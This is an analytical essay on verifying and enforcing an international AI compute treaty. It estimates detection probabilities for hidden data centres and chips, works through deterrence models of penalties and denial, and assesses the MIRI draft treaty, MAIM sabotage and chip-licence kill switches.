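The severe treatment of Iraq is therefore a poor guide to what a major power would risk. Iraq had just lost a war, had few allies and could not veto Security Council resolutions. The United States and China, the first parties to the MIRI draft, are both permanent members of the Council with nuclear weapons, and many other countries depend on them for trade. The same evidence of a violation would be much less likely to bring a severe penalty against either of them.

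## How likely a compute treaty is to detect a violation

Other governments can respond to a violation only if they know about it. No compute treaty has yet been tested, so estimates of how likely one would be to detect a violation have to draw on nuclear inspections, which have had numerical goals since the 1970s, and on how well outsiders can find data centres and chips today.

### Numbers for nuclear inspectors

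In 1977 an advisory group proposed figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency for how much missing material its inspectors should be able to detect, how quickly, with what probability, and with how many false alarms. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group called the figures provisional guidelines rather than requirements, and the agency accepted them as such.

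The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a *significant quantity* of nuclear material as roughly what a state might need for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a state diverted that much, checks on its material accounts were meant to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss where the agency wanted a high probability of detection, and a 20 per cent chance where it accepted a low one. The false alarm rate was usually 5 per cent or less.

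Inspectors reach these probabilities by deciding how many items to check. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so a state has to empty four of them to get a significant quantity. If inspectors open n containers at random and always notice an empty one, their chance of missing all four is about

(1 − n/100)⁴

Opening 44 containers gives a 90 per cent chance of detection. Opening six gives slightly more than 20 per cent.

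The same method would work for chips in a declared data centre. If a government needs to remove 100 chips out of 10,000, inspectors who check about 230 at random have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the government needs only 16, the largest group of H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, inspectors have to check about 1,340 for the same chance.

The agency also has goals for how quickly it should detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel. The detection goals are one month for the most directly usable material, three months for irradiated material and a year for material that needs further processing, such as natural uranium. A state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection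 could therefore finish the parts about three weeks before the next one.

The 90 per cent figure applies to material that a state has declared. In the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some states, the IAEA began to consider each country's nuclear activities as a whole. The 2022 edition of its glossary describes targets set for each state after an analysis of the plausible ways that state could obtain material for a weapon. A compute treaty would need the same kind of analysis, because a government could cheat at sites that inspectors don't visit.

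### The weakest route

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides inspectors' work into three tasks. Inspectors must check what declared chips are being used for, follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and find existing chips that a government has hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, expect checks on declared chips to work because inspectors can, as a last resort, have a data centre switched off. They are also optimistic about checking new chips, since so few companies can make them. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. Both judgements are about technical feasibility, and they admit that neither task has a complete solution yet. They don't discuss how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which may be harder.

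They consider finding hidden chips the task most likely to fail. It matters disproportionately because a careful violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. Suppose a treaty would detect 95 per cent of violations at declared sites, 90 per cent of attempts to divert new chips and 30 per cent of hidden data centres. The average is about 72 per cent, but a government that knows these figures will build a hidden data centre and face a 30 per cent risk of detection. Improving the checks at declared sites to 99 per cent would not change its decision. Nagin's thieves likewise avoid the 90 guarded opportunities and take the other ten.

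Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals and found that the proposals focus most on declared chips. This is understandable, since it is easier to design a sensor for a building whose location is known.

### Several chances to detect the same site

A treaty can have more than one way of finding a hidden data centre. Satellites might photograph it, electricity records might show unusual demand, or an employee might talk. If these layers fail independently, and layer i detects the site with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of them does is

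1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the layers together. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Six layers with a 30 per cent chance each would together detect 88 per cent of violations, close to the nuclear inspectors' high level, although each one alone would usually fail.

Real layers are unlikely to be so independent. A government that learns how the inspectors work can prepare for all of their methods at once. Let s be the chance of a shared failure that defeats every layer. The combined probability is then

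(1 − s) × [1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is now the chance that a layer works when there is no shared failure. Suppose s is 25 per cent and each layer otherwise has a 40 per cent chance of detecting the site. On average each layer still detects 30 per cent of violations, so a test of any one layer would show no difference. The difference appears when inspectors combine them.

| Number of layers | Independent failures | Some shared failures |
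|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 59% |
| 6 | 88% | 72% |
| 12 | 99% | 75% |

With shared failures, even a hundred layers could not detect more than 75 per cent of violations. Past a certain point, money would be better spent making the existing sensors less likely to fail together than adding another. Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If six layers each independently flag 5 per cent of innocent sites, more than a quarter of innocent sites will set off at least one.

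Satellite images and electricity records are likely to miss the same small sites, because a smaller site is harder to see and also uses less electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the two methods as independent because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power, but this reasoning applies to large sites.

Informants seem more promising. If 200 people know about a secret data centre, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of telling a foreign government, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. Small sites employ fewer people, so they are harder to detect this way too. The calculation may overstate the chance of detection, because it assumes that people decide independently, and the same loyalty or fear could keep everyone quiet.

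### Above and below ten megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can detect sites down to about 10 megawatts (MW) of power, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can find most undisguised data centres above that size, but detection gets much worse below it.

The main clue to a data centre is its cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but gives off as much heat as a far larger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is conspicuous. But a smaller site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket.

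Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Cooperating governments could visit every one. For data centres above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and many other businesses use that much power around the clock.

The evidence for a limit at exactly 10 MW is thin. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres. The program found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A program that could recognise half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

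The perfect score on large sites also needs some caution, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites there were. If there were 20, a program with a true success rate of 86 per cent would have about a one in twenty chance of finding them all.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis of public information, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not show that smaller ones can't be. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and treaty inspectors would mostly be looking for hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider concealment under-investigated. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

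Detection methods could improve before any treaty exists. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that research and government policy in the next few years could make verification cheaper and reduce the security concerns it raises. If so, governments could accept more monitoring before inspection became too dangerous to allow, the limit Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Counting the chips

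Inspectors can also trace where individual chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten report figures from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI hardware. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. It identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent, but it searched only for large sites.

Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips to China without naming an owner. The others belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave on the order of a million unexplained. If each were equal to an H100, they would fill 100 data centres of the size that satellites can barely find.

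A treaty should do better than this, because it could give inspectors access to sales records that outside researchers don't have. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, proposes that the United States and China agree to locate all existing chips and move them to data centres that both can audit. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of chips. Plan A is a scenario in which the American government makes only good decisions, so the estimate probably describes a very well-run treaty.

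Inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of the world's chips and still miss a violation, if a government has deliberately hidden the rest. The share of chips located is therefore not the probability of catching a violator. On Epoch's count, 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, far more than the 16 that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

The hidden chips would be a serious problem mainly if one government controlled most of them, and much less dangerous if they were spread among thousands of small firms that had failed to fill in a form. A percentage for the whole world doesn't show which is the case, so inspectors would need to know who last owned the missing chips as well as how many there were.

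### What export controls can tell us

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a compute treaty that a government already enforces. *Introducing Plan A* presents its own controls on new chips as a tighter version of these. The enforcement record for export controls cannot provide a detection rate without an estimate of how much smuggling goes undetected.

Prosecution and seizure figures cover only the smuggling that officials discover. Suppose they discover 10,000 smuggled chips in a year. The detection rate would be 50 per cent if smugglers moved 20,000 chips in total, but only 5 per cent if they moved 200,000. A rise in seizures could mean either better enforcement or more smuggling. The number of untraced chips doesn't show how many were smuggled either, because most may belong to lawful buyers whom Epoch could not identify.

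Officials enforcing export controls are also in a weaker position than treaty inspectors would be, because they usually can't enter the building abroad where a chip ends up. Treaty inspectors could compare the seller's records with the chips at the destination, much as the Danish tax authority compares a salary with the employer's report. That comparison would reveal a missing chip even if nobody had seen it leave. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include measures to detect illegal chip trade, so this check may need more attention.

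A chip's location does not show who is using it. A Chinese firm can rent processors in a data centre abroad without any chip entering China, so a customs officer would find nothing wrong.

The penalties for breaking export controls are also weak evidence of how well a treaty would deter governments. The United States can fine an exporter or prosecute a smuggler it arrests, but neither penalty falls on the government that wanted the chips, and that government could find another trader. Even a complete record of fines and prison terms would therefore show only how well the controls deter traders.

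### When the discovery comes

Inspectors who miss a hidden site in one month may find it in the next. If the chance of discovery is h every month, the chance of discovery within t months is

1 − (1 − h)^t

| Chance each month | Within 6 months | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 22% | 52% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 84% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 98% |

A 5 per cent monthly chance of detection adds up to 84 per cent over three years, but most of that may come too late. If the forbidden training takes six months, inspectors have a 26 per cent chance of discovering the site while they can still stop it. There is a further 58 per cent chance that they discover it in the next two and a half years, when the violator already has the finished model and, in Brown and Reynolds's terms, faces a penalty but keeps the gain.

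The formula also assumes that every site is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of hidden sites have a 10 per cent chance of being found each month and the other half can't be found at all. The average chance in the first month is still 5 per cent, but only 49 per cent of the sites are found within three years. A site that has stayed hidden for two years has probably done so because it is hard to find, so past success at finding sites is a poor guide to the chance of finding those that remain.

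Nuclear inspectors base their deadlines on how long a state needs to make bomb parts. The equivalent for a compute treaty is how long a hidden site needs to finish a forbidden training run. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a set limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table gives calculated training times for H100 chips running at half their rated speed.

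| Chips at the hidden site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

The MIRI draft has the lowest limit, 10^24 FLOP. A site with 10,000 chips could exceed it in a weekend, and monthly inspections could not prevent that. Inspectors would have to find the site before training began. The draft helps by making an unmonitored cluster a violation, so governments could act as soon as they found one, even if no one had trained a model there.

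Passing the limit would not give the violator a decisive strategic advantage, however. Developers had already trained models far beyond it by 2025, and none of those models let its owner dominate all rivals. A violator seeking that advantage would probably need far more computation, which would give inspectors far more time to find the site. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the 10,000-chip site would have to stay hidden for more than six years to reach it. Even with a 5 per cent monthly chance of detection, inspectors would find 98 per cent of such sites before training finished, if the chance stayed constant.

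Better algorithms would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold reduction in the compute required each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^25 in three years, and the 10,000-chip site could then produce it in three months. Restrictions on research might slow this progress, but the same number of inspectors would have to work much faster to be as likely to detect a violation. *Introducing Plan A* warns that agreements of this kind become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers.

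The AI Futures Project calculates that a government training a military AI on the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. Over ten years, even a 2 per cent monthly chance of discovery adds up to 91 per cent. But the estimate of a decade depends on how much progress a small project can make with few chips. If the project obtained better algorithms from legal laboratories and needed only two years, the chance of discovering it before it succeeded would fall to 38 per cent at the same monthly rate.

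## Weighing detection against penalties in a compute treaty

Whether a secret training run is worth attempting depends on how likely the other parties are to punish it, how severe the punishment would be, and whether the violator would keep the model afterwards. Becker's model includes the certainty and severity of punishment, and Brown and Reynolds's version adds the offender's loss of what they gained from the crime.

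### When cheating does not pay

Let G be the prize, F the penalty, and p the certainty of punishment, which already includes the chance that the other parties respond. Let r be the share of the prize that a punished violator keeps. On average, cheating brings

(1 − p)G + p(rG − F)

If complying brings zero, cheating does not pay when

F > G[1 − p(1 − r)] ÷ p

The table shows how many times larger than the prize the penalty must be.

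| Certainty | Violator keeps the prize (r = 1) | Keeps half (r = 0.5) | Loses it (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Confiscating the prize always lowers the required penalty by exactly the value of the prize. At 20 per cent certainty this helps little, because the penalty must still be four times the prize, down from five. At 90 per cent it removes nine-tenths of the penalty. Certainty and confiscation therefore strengthen each other. Raising certainty from 20 to 90 per cent cuts the required penalty to less than a quarter if the violator keeps the prize, and to a thirty-sixth if the prize is confiscated.

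A violator who is caught early can lose the prize as well as face the penalty. In the earlier example of a hidden site, inspectors had a 26 per cent chance of finding it before training finished and an 84 per cent chance of finding it within three years. If every discovery leads to a penalty, the penalty must be at least 0.87 times the prize to deter the violation.

Suppose negotiators could pay for another 16 percentage points of detection. The required penalty falls to 0.74 times the prize if the money goes on finding sites that would otherwise have escaped, but only after training has finished. It falls to 0.69 if the money goes on finding sites sooner that inspectors would have found anyway, and to 0.58 if it goes on finding sites in time that would otherwise have escaped. Daley (2026) makes the practical point in *Proving the Negative* that verification "provides information, not a warning"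 when it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

The condition assumes that governments are risk neutral. A cautious government would be easier to deter, and one gambling to avoid a defeat would be harder to deter. The condition also assumes a single attempt, although a government that loses one hidden site may build another.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the other parties can stop a project once they have found it. After the United States discovered their violations, the Soviet Union kept its illegal radar for six years and North Korea went on to test bombs. If the parties can punish the violator but can't stop the project, the violator still gets the project's benefits, however early they find the site.

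A government may also fear what it is building. Suppose success is worth 100, but the project has a one in four chance of ending in a catastrophe, which counts as a loss of 300. The average gain is then zero, and no penalty is needed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes this fear in a model of defection from an AI agreement. In the model, a government that is certain to win still won't defect if the probability of doom is high enough. The paper calls this result obviously unrealistic, because a government that was sure of winning could give up some of its lead to make the project safer. Fear of catastrophe helps deterrence most when the race is close.

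### A prize larger than any penalty

The other parties can impose only so much. If F is the largest penalty available, the same condition gives the certainty they need:

p > G ÷ [F + (1 − r)G]

| Prize compared with the largest penalty | Certainty needed if the violator loses the prize | If it keeps the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% | 50% |
| Equal | 50% | No certainty is enough |
| 10 times as large | 91% | No certainty is enough |
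| 100 times as large | 99% | No certainty is enough |

A decisive strategic advantage probably belongs in the lower rows. Daley notes that a leader who expected such an advantage would have no incentive to accept monitoring. A leader who joined anyway might, after succeeding, be strong enough to refuse any punishment, so the prospect of late discovery would not deter cheating. In the hidden-site example, only the 26 per cent chance of discovery during training would then count, and the required penalty would rise from 0.87 to about 2.8 times the prize.

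*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this situation with nuclear deterrence. Let π be the chance that a surprise attack destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π

With an attack cost of 10, a loss of 1,000 from retaliation and a 20 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, victory would have to be worth more than 4,050 to justify an attack. Without retaliation, the threshold would be only 50. The paper assumes that a country with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every kind of thinking) would dominate its rival completely if the AI did what its makers wanted. The rival could not strike back, so the threshold of 4,050 would no longer apply.

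That assumption is strong. On the day a training run ends, the rival still has its submarines and missiles, and the winner needs time to turn a model into weapons or defences. Detecting the violation during that period could still matter. Nobody knows how long the period would last, and a violator might well expect it to be short.

### Making the violation fail

If nobody can punish a successful violator, deterrence has to come mainly from denial, which means making the violation likely to fail. With no penalty, a government that cheats gains (1 − p)G on average, where p is the chance of failure and G is the value of success. This is more than zero unless failure is certain, so denial deters only if the attempt costs something. A project that costs a twentieth of G is not worth starting if it has more than a 95 per cent chance of failing. If G is larger and the project costs the same, the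 chance of failure has to be even higher to deter it.

Denial still has an advantage over punishment, because a violation that fails does little harm even if the threat of failure did not deter it. For example, one treaty might severely punish half of all violations, but only after they have succeeded, while another stops 95 per cent of them and punishes nobody. If one government in ten misjudges the threat and cheats under the first treaty, and every government cheats under the second, then one in ten succeeds under the first but only one in twenty under the second.

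Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much detection a pause in AI development would need if the only consequence of discovery were a return to racing. The model has a leader and a follower, with these payoffs for each:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other races ahead | 0.6 |

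A country that finds its rival cheating restarts its own programme, since racing is worth more to it than waiting. The cheater's payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.0 if the rival finds out in time, and rises to 3.2 if it doesn't. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to leave the cheater worse off on average. The threat of returning to the situation before the treaty deters cheating here because both countries lose a great deal when the treaty ends, although Iklé doubted that such a threat alone would deter anyone.

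With a 32 per cent chance of timely detection, a government that misjudged the odds and cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 5 per cent would take about eight times as much monitoring. The countries in Gan's example would refuse to pay for this, because raising the chance of timely detection above 49 per cent would cost more than the treaty is worth to them.

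Gan sets the value of controlling advanced AI at 4 and says that no evidence guides the choice. If the value is 40, the required chance of detection rises to 66 per cent. But it never goes above 70 per cent, however high the value, because a higher value also increases what a cheater loses if discovered. A country that keeps to the treaty expects to get half of the control eventually, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of the 40 per cent it faces in a race.

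This is the best reason to think that a treaty could work even when the prize is enormous. It depends on governments believing that a race is dangerous and that the treaty will leave them a fair share. If they put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 20 per cent, deterring cheating for a very large prize would require an 88 per cent chance of detection.

Denial also gets harder with time. Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, so a follower that began cheating at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that began two years later would need only 5.7. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so each month of monitoring has to be more thorough. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the treaty is worth. Sytsma (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about export controls and restrictions on cloud computing in *The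 Economics of AI Counterproliferation*. As an AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce, more actors find it worth acquiring, so controls that raise the cost only delay its spread for a limited time.

The date in Gan's example is only illustrative, because it depends on hypothetical payoffs and on the assumption that the moment the follower overtakes the leader is decisive. In the same calibration, a leader that paused for the full three years and then restarted would still reach the most advanced stage first.

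### Why penalties still matter

No proposed detection system comes close to certainty, at least for smaller hidden sites, and governments may refuse to admit inspectors who could get closer. A penalty can make up some of the difference. If a discovered cheater in Gan's example also suffered a penalty worth 1.0, a 22 per cent chance of timely detection would be enough to deter it, instead of 32 per cent. The treaty could also work with 4.4 months to respond instead of 6.9, so it would still hold after two years. In theory, a penalty that deters everyone never has to be imposed.

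Penalties may also deter people who would gain little from a violation. A government may hope to dominate the world, but the engineer who runs its hidden data centre gets a salary and perhaps some official recognition. The MIRI draft requires each country to punish its own researchers severely enough to deter forbidden research. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

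Domestic penalties would probably stop many private projects. They would do much less against a secret state programme, because its staff would be obeying the government that was supposed to prosecute them. Making violations an international crime might worry those staff a little more, since a later government could prosecute them or another country could arrest them when they travelled.

### The largest fine honest members will accept

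Gan assumes that every finding of a violation is true. False alarms limit how severe penalties can be, because an honest government may stay out of a treaty that could punish it by mistake. A small model posted online in August 2026 calculates this limit. Its author has no formal training in game theory and used AI to check the calculations, but the algebra is simple and correct. The model is about AI developers deciding whether to join a global scheme, but the same reasoning applies to governments.

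Multiplied by 100, the model's figures are as follows. Membership is worth 48 and following the rules costs 20, so an honest member gains 28. A cheater saves the 20, gains another 35 and spends 10 on hiding, so cheating brings 45 more than complying. The scheme punishes half of cheaters and, by mistake, 6 per cent of honest members. The fine has to satisfy two conditions:

to deter cheating: fine > 45 ÷ (0.50 − 0.06) ≈ 102

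to keep honest members: fine < 28 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 467

Any fine between 102 and 467 works. The table changes the figures to see when the range disappears.

| Case | Smallest fine that deters | Largest fine honest members accept | Does any fine work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 102 | 467 | Yes |
| 24% of honest members punished | 173 | 117 | No |
| Gain from cheating is 350 instead of 35 | 818 | 467 | No |
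| Gain of 350, 90% of cheaters punished | 429 | 467 | Yes, barely |
| Gain of 350, 3% of honest members punished | 766 | 933 | Yes |
| Gain of 350, lost if the cheater is punished | 420 | 467 | Yes, barely |

When the gain from cheating is ten times as large, any fine high enough to deter it also drives honest members out of the treaty. Either more accurate detection or removing the gain solves the problem.

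The two conditions can be combined into one. Some fine will work if

extra gain from cheating ÷ honest member's gain from joining < (chance of punishing a cheater ÷ chance of punishing an honest member) − 1

The fraction on the right is the strength of the evidence from Bayes' theorem, applied to punishments instead of alarms. With the original figures it is about 8.3, so cheating can be deterred if it brings up to 7.3 times what an honest member gains from joining. The size of the fine does not appear in this condition, so changing it can't help when the evidence is too weak relative to the gain from cheating.

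The limit is looser than the table suggests for two reasons. First, membership becomes more valuable as more of the world's AI capacity joins. In the model, full participation raises the value of membership from 48 to 80 and the largest acceptable fine from 467 to 1,000. A government that thought the treaty was preventing human extinction would accept a far larger fine. Second, the model treats a mistaken punishment as permanent. If an honest member could recover half of what it lost, it would accept a fine twice as large. Such recovery is possible with sanctions, which can end when a mistake comes to light, but not with air strikes.

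### What the MIRI draft threatens

Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of a violation must first acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council then agrees on a challenge inspection, the government must let inspectors in within 24 hours. These deadlines are short by the standards of arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, allows ten days for the explanation alone.

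If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the government give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls *protective actions*. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, governments should first try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The early steps are mild, which is consistent with Stigler's argument about marginal deterrence.

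A government with credible evidence may take protective actions without the Council's approval, so a violator can't protect itself with a veto. To limit abuse, the draft requires a government that attacks to publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and bars it from using the attack to seize territory or change a regime. The Council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties, including the one under attack, promise not to retaliate.

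Protective actions work mostly by denial. An attack must stop once the forbidden project has ended, so the violator loses the project and its hardware, but the attacker is not allowed to go on to punish it. Sanctions could add a penalty, but it would probably be small compared with a decisive strategic advantage. In the deterrence condition, the draft relies much more on a low r than on a high F.

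Scher and colleagues say they made the threat explicit because clear incentives deter better. They particularly want to deter leaders who mistakenly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. They cite several precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but the first parties to the treaty would be the United States and China, which both do. It is hard to believe that either would keep a promise not to respond if the other bombed its data centres. The threat therefore seems credible against most countries, but much less so against these two, which are the most likely to build superintelligence.

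### Sabotage without a treaty

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Each government holds back because it expects this response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default. It is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it, and governments could deliberately improve both abilities.

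David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that MAIM fails several standard tests of deterrence. One problem is deciding when to attack. Hendrycks has suggested attacking when thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people. Abecassis thinks this is very late, and that a country could approach that point in steps too small to justify an attack. A rival would also struggle to judge a model's capabilities from abroad, since even its developers often can't predict them. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win governments the right to inspect. Abecassis finds this circular, because governments need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

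Abecassis's other main objection is that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going, but more slowly. He admits that war games are weak evidence, but the point about saved versions is hard to answer.

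Under the deterrence condition, sabotage that only delays a project must be backed by a larger penalty than sabotage that ends it. If sabotage is 90 per cent likely and the delay reduces the prize's value to the violator by 30 per cent, deterrence requires a further penalty of 0.81 times the prize, compared with 0.11 if sabotage ended the project. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to threaten attacks on targets unrelated to AI, with a much greater risk of war.

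But the value of a delay depends on how close the race is. A country six months ahead that loses eight months to sabotage is no longer ahead, and if the prize goes to whoever finishes first, it has lost what it hoped to gain. Repeated sabotage might therefore deny a country the advantage even without stopping its project. This works only if the rival is close behind and can protect its own project better than the leader can.

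*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to MAIM, though it accepts many of the dangers. The threat deters only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it. Better chips and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary. It might also make AI more dangerous, because governments would want systems that strongly favour their own side and police the other. The paper replies that an open race also raises the risk of escalation. That is a fair reason to prefer MAIM to racing, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a treaty.

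Abecassis would keep the threat but apply it much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering too many in one place. A foreign government can observe a chip factory more easily than a model's abilities, and has years to respond instead of weeks. The MIRI draft does this with its limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

### Penalties built into the chips

A milder penalty would be to disable a country's AI chips. Suppose each chip needed a digital licence that lapsed after 30 days unless both the United States and China renewed it. A government that refused an inspection would not get its licences renewed, and its declared chips would stop working within a month.

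Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can't order sanctions unless both countries agree, so either can block sanctions against itself. If licences lapsed unless renewed, either country could penalise the other by not renewing them. No president would have to order an attack or persuade allies to give up trade. The penalty could also start small. The hardware-guarantees paper notes that its model treats all defection alike, when real misconduct ranges from turning away one inspector to running a secret data centre. The parties could suspend a few licences for the first and all of them for the second. Daley's examples of graduated consequences are similarly modest: tougher inspections and the suspension of market access.

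Because the penalty is easy to impose, it is also easy to abuse. A government could withhold licences during a quarrel about tariffs, and hospitals and businesses that relied on the chips would suffer along with any violator. Renewing the licences would limit the damage from an honest mistake, but countries might still refuse to let a rival switch off part of their economy.

The technology is not ready either. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe secure processors that would sit beside AI chips and control, for example, which other chips they could connect to. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. These safeguards would be hard to build because they would have to resist a state's intelligence service for a decade. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in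 under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but that most of the mechanisms they review need years of research.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a harsher penalty, *Mutually Assured Compute Destruction*. If the agreement collapsed, the two sides would destroy the computing power built since it began, for instance with kill switches that each holds over the other's. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the danger this responds to. Chips would pile up during a long slowdown, so a race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been an agreement. Forethought considers this added danger a minor drawback if an ordinary race would almost certainly have killed everyone, but a major one if the risk was 10 per cent and a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow.

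The stockpile could also weaken the threat to restart. In Gan's example, a country that discovers cheating values racing at 1.0 and waiting at 0.6, so it would race. If the extra chips raised the risk of catastrophe in a race from 40 per cent to more than 53 per cent, the country would rather wait, and the threat would no longer deter cheating. Destroying the chips would make a race slower and keep the threat believable, provided that both sides' switches worked.

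The next table applies the deterrence condition to four responses. It assumes that the other parties detect 90 per cent of violations and always accept the evidence. The probability of each response is invented, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Response | Chance that it happens after detection | Share of the prize the violator keeps | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
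| Trade sanctions after training | 50% | All | 2.2 |
| Air strike during training | 10% | None | 10.1 |
| Sabotage that delays the project | 60% | 70% | 1.6 |
| Lapsing chip licences | 95% | None | 0.17 |

The threat of an air strike deters least, although it looks strongest, because a violator expects it to be carried out only one time in ten. Lapsing licences need the smallest extra penalty, but even that penalty, worth 17 per cent of a decisive strategic advantage, might be more than anyone could impose. Licences would also work only on chips that had the lock. A government that hid ordinary chips before the treaty began could lose the licences for all its declared chips and keep training on the hidden ones, so the other parties would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage and air strikes.
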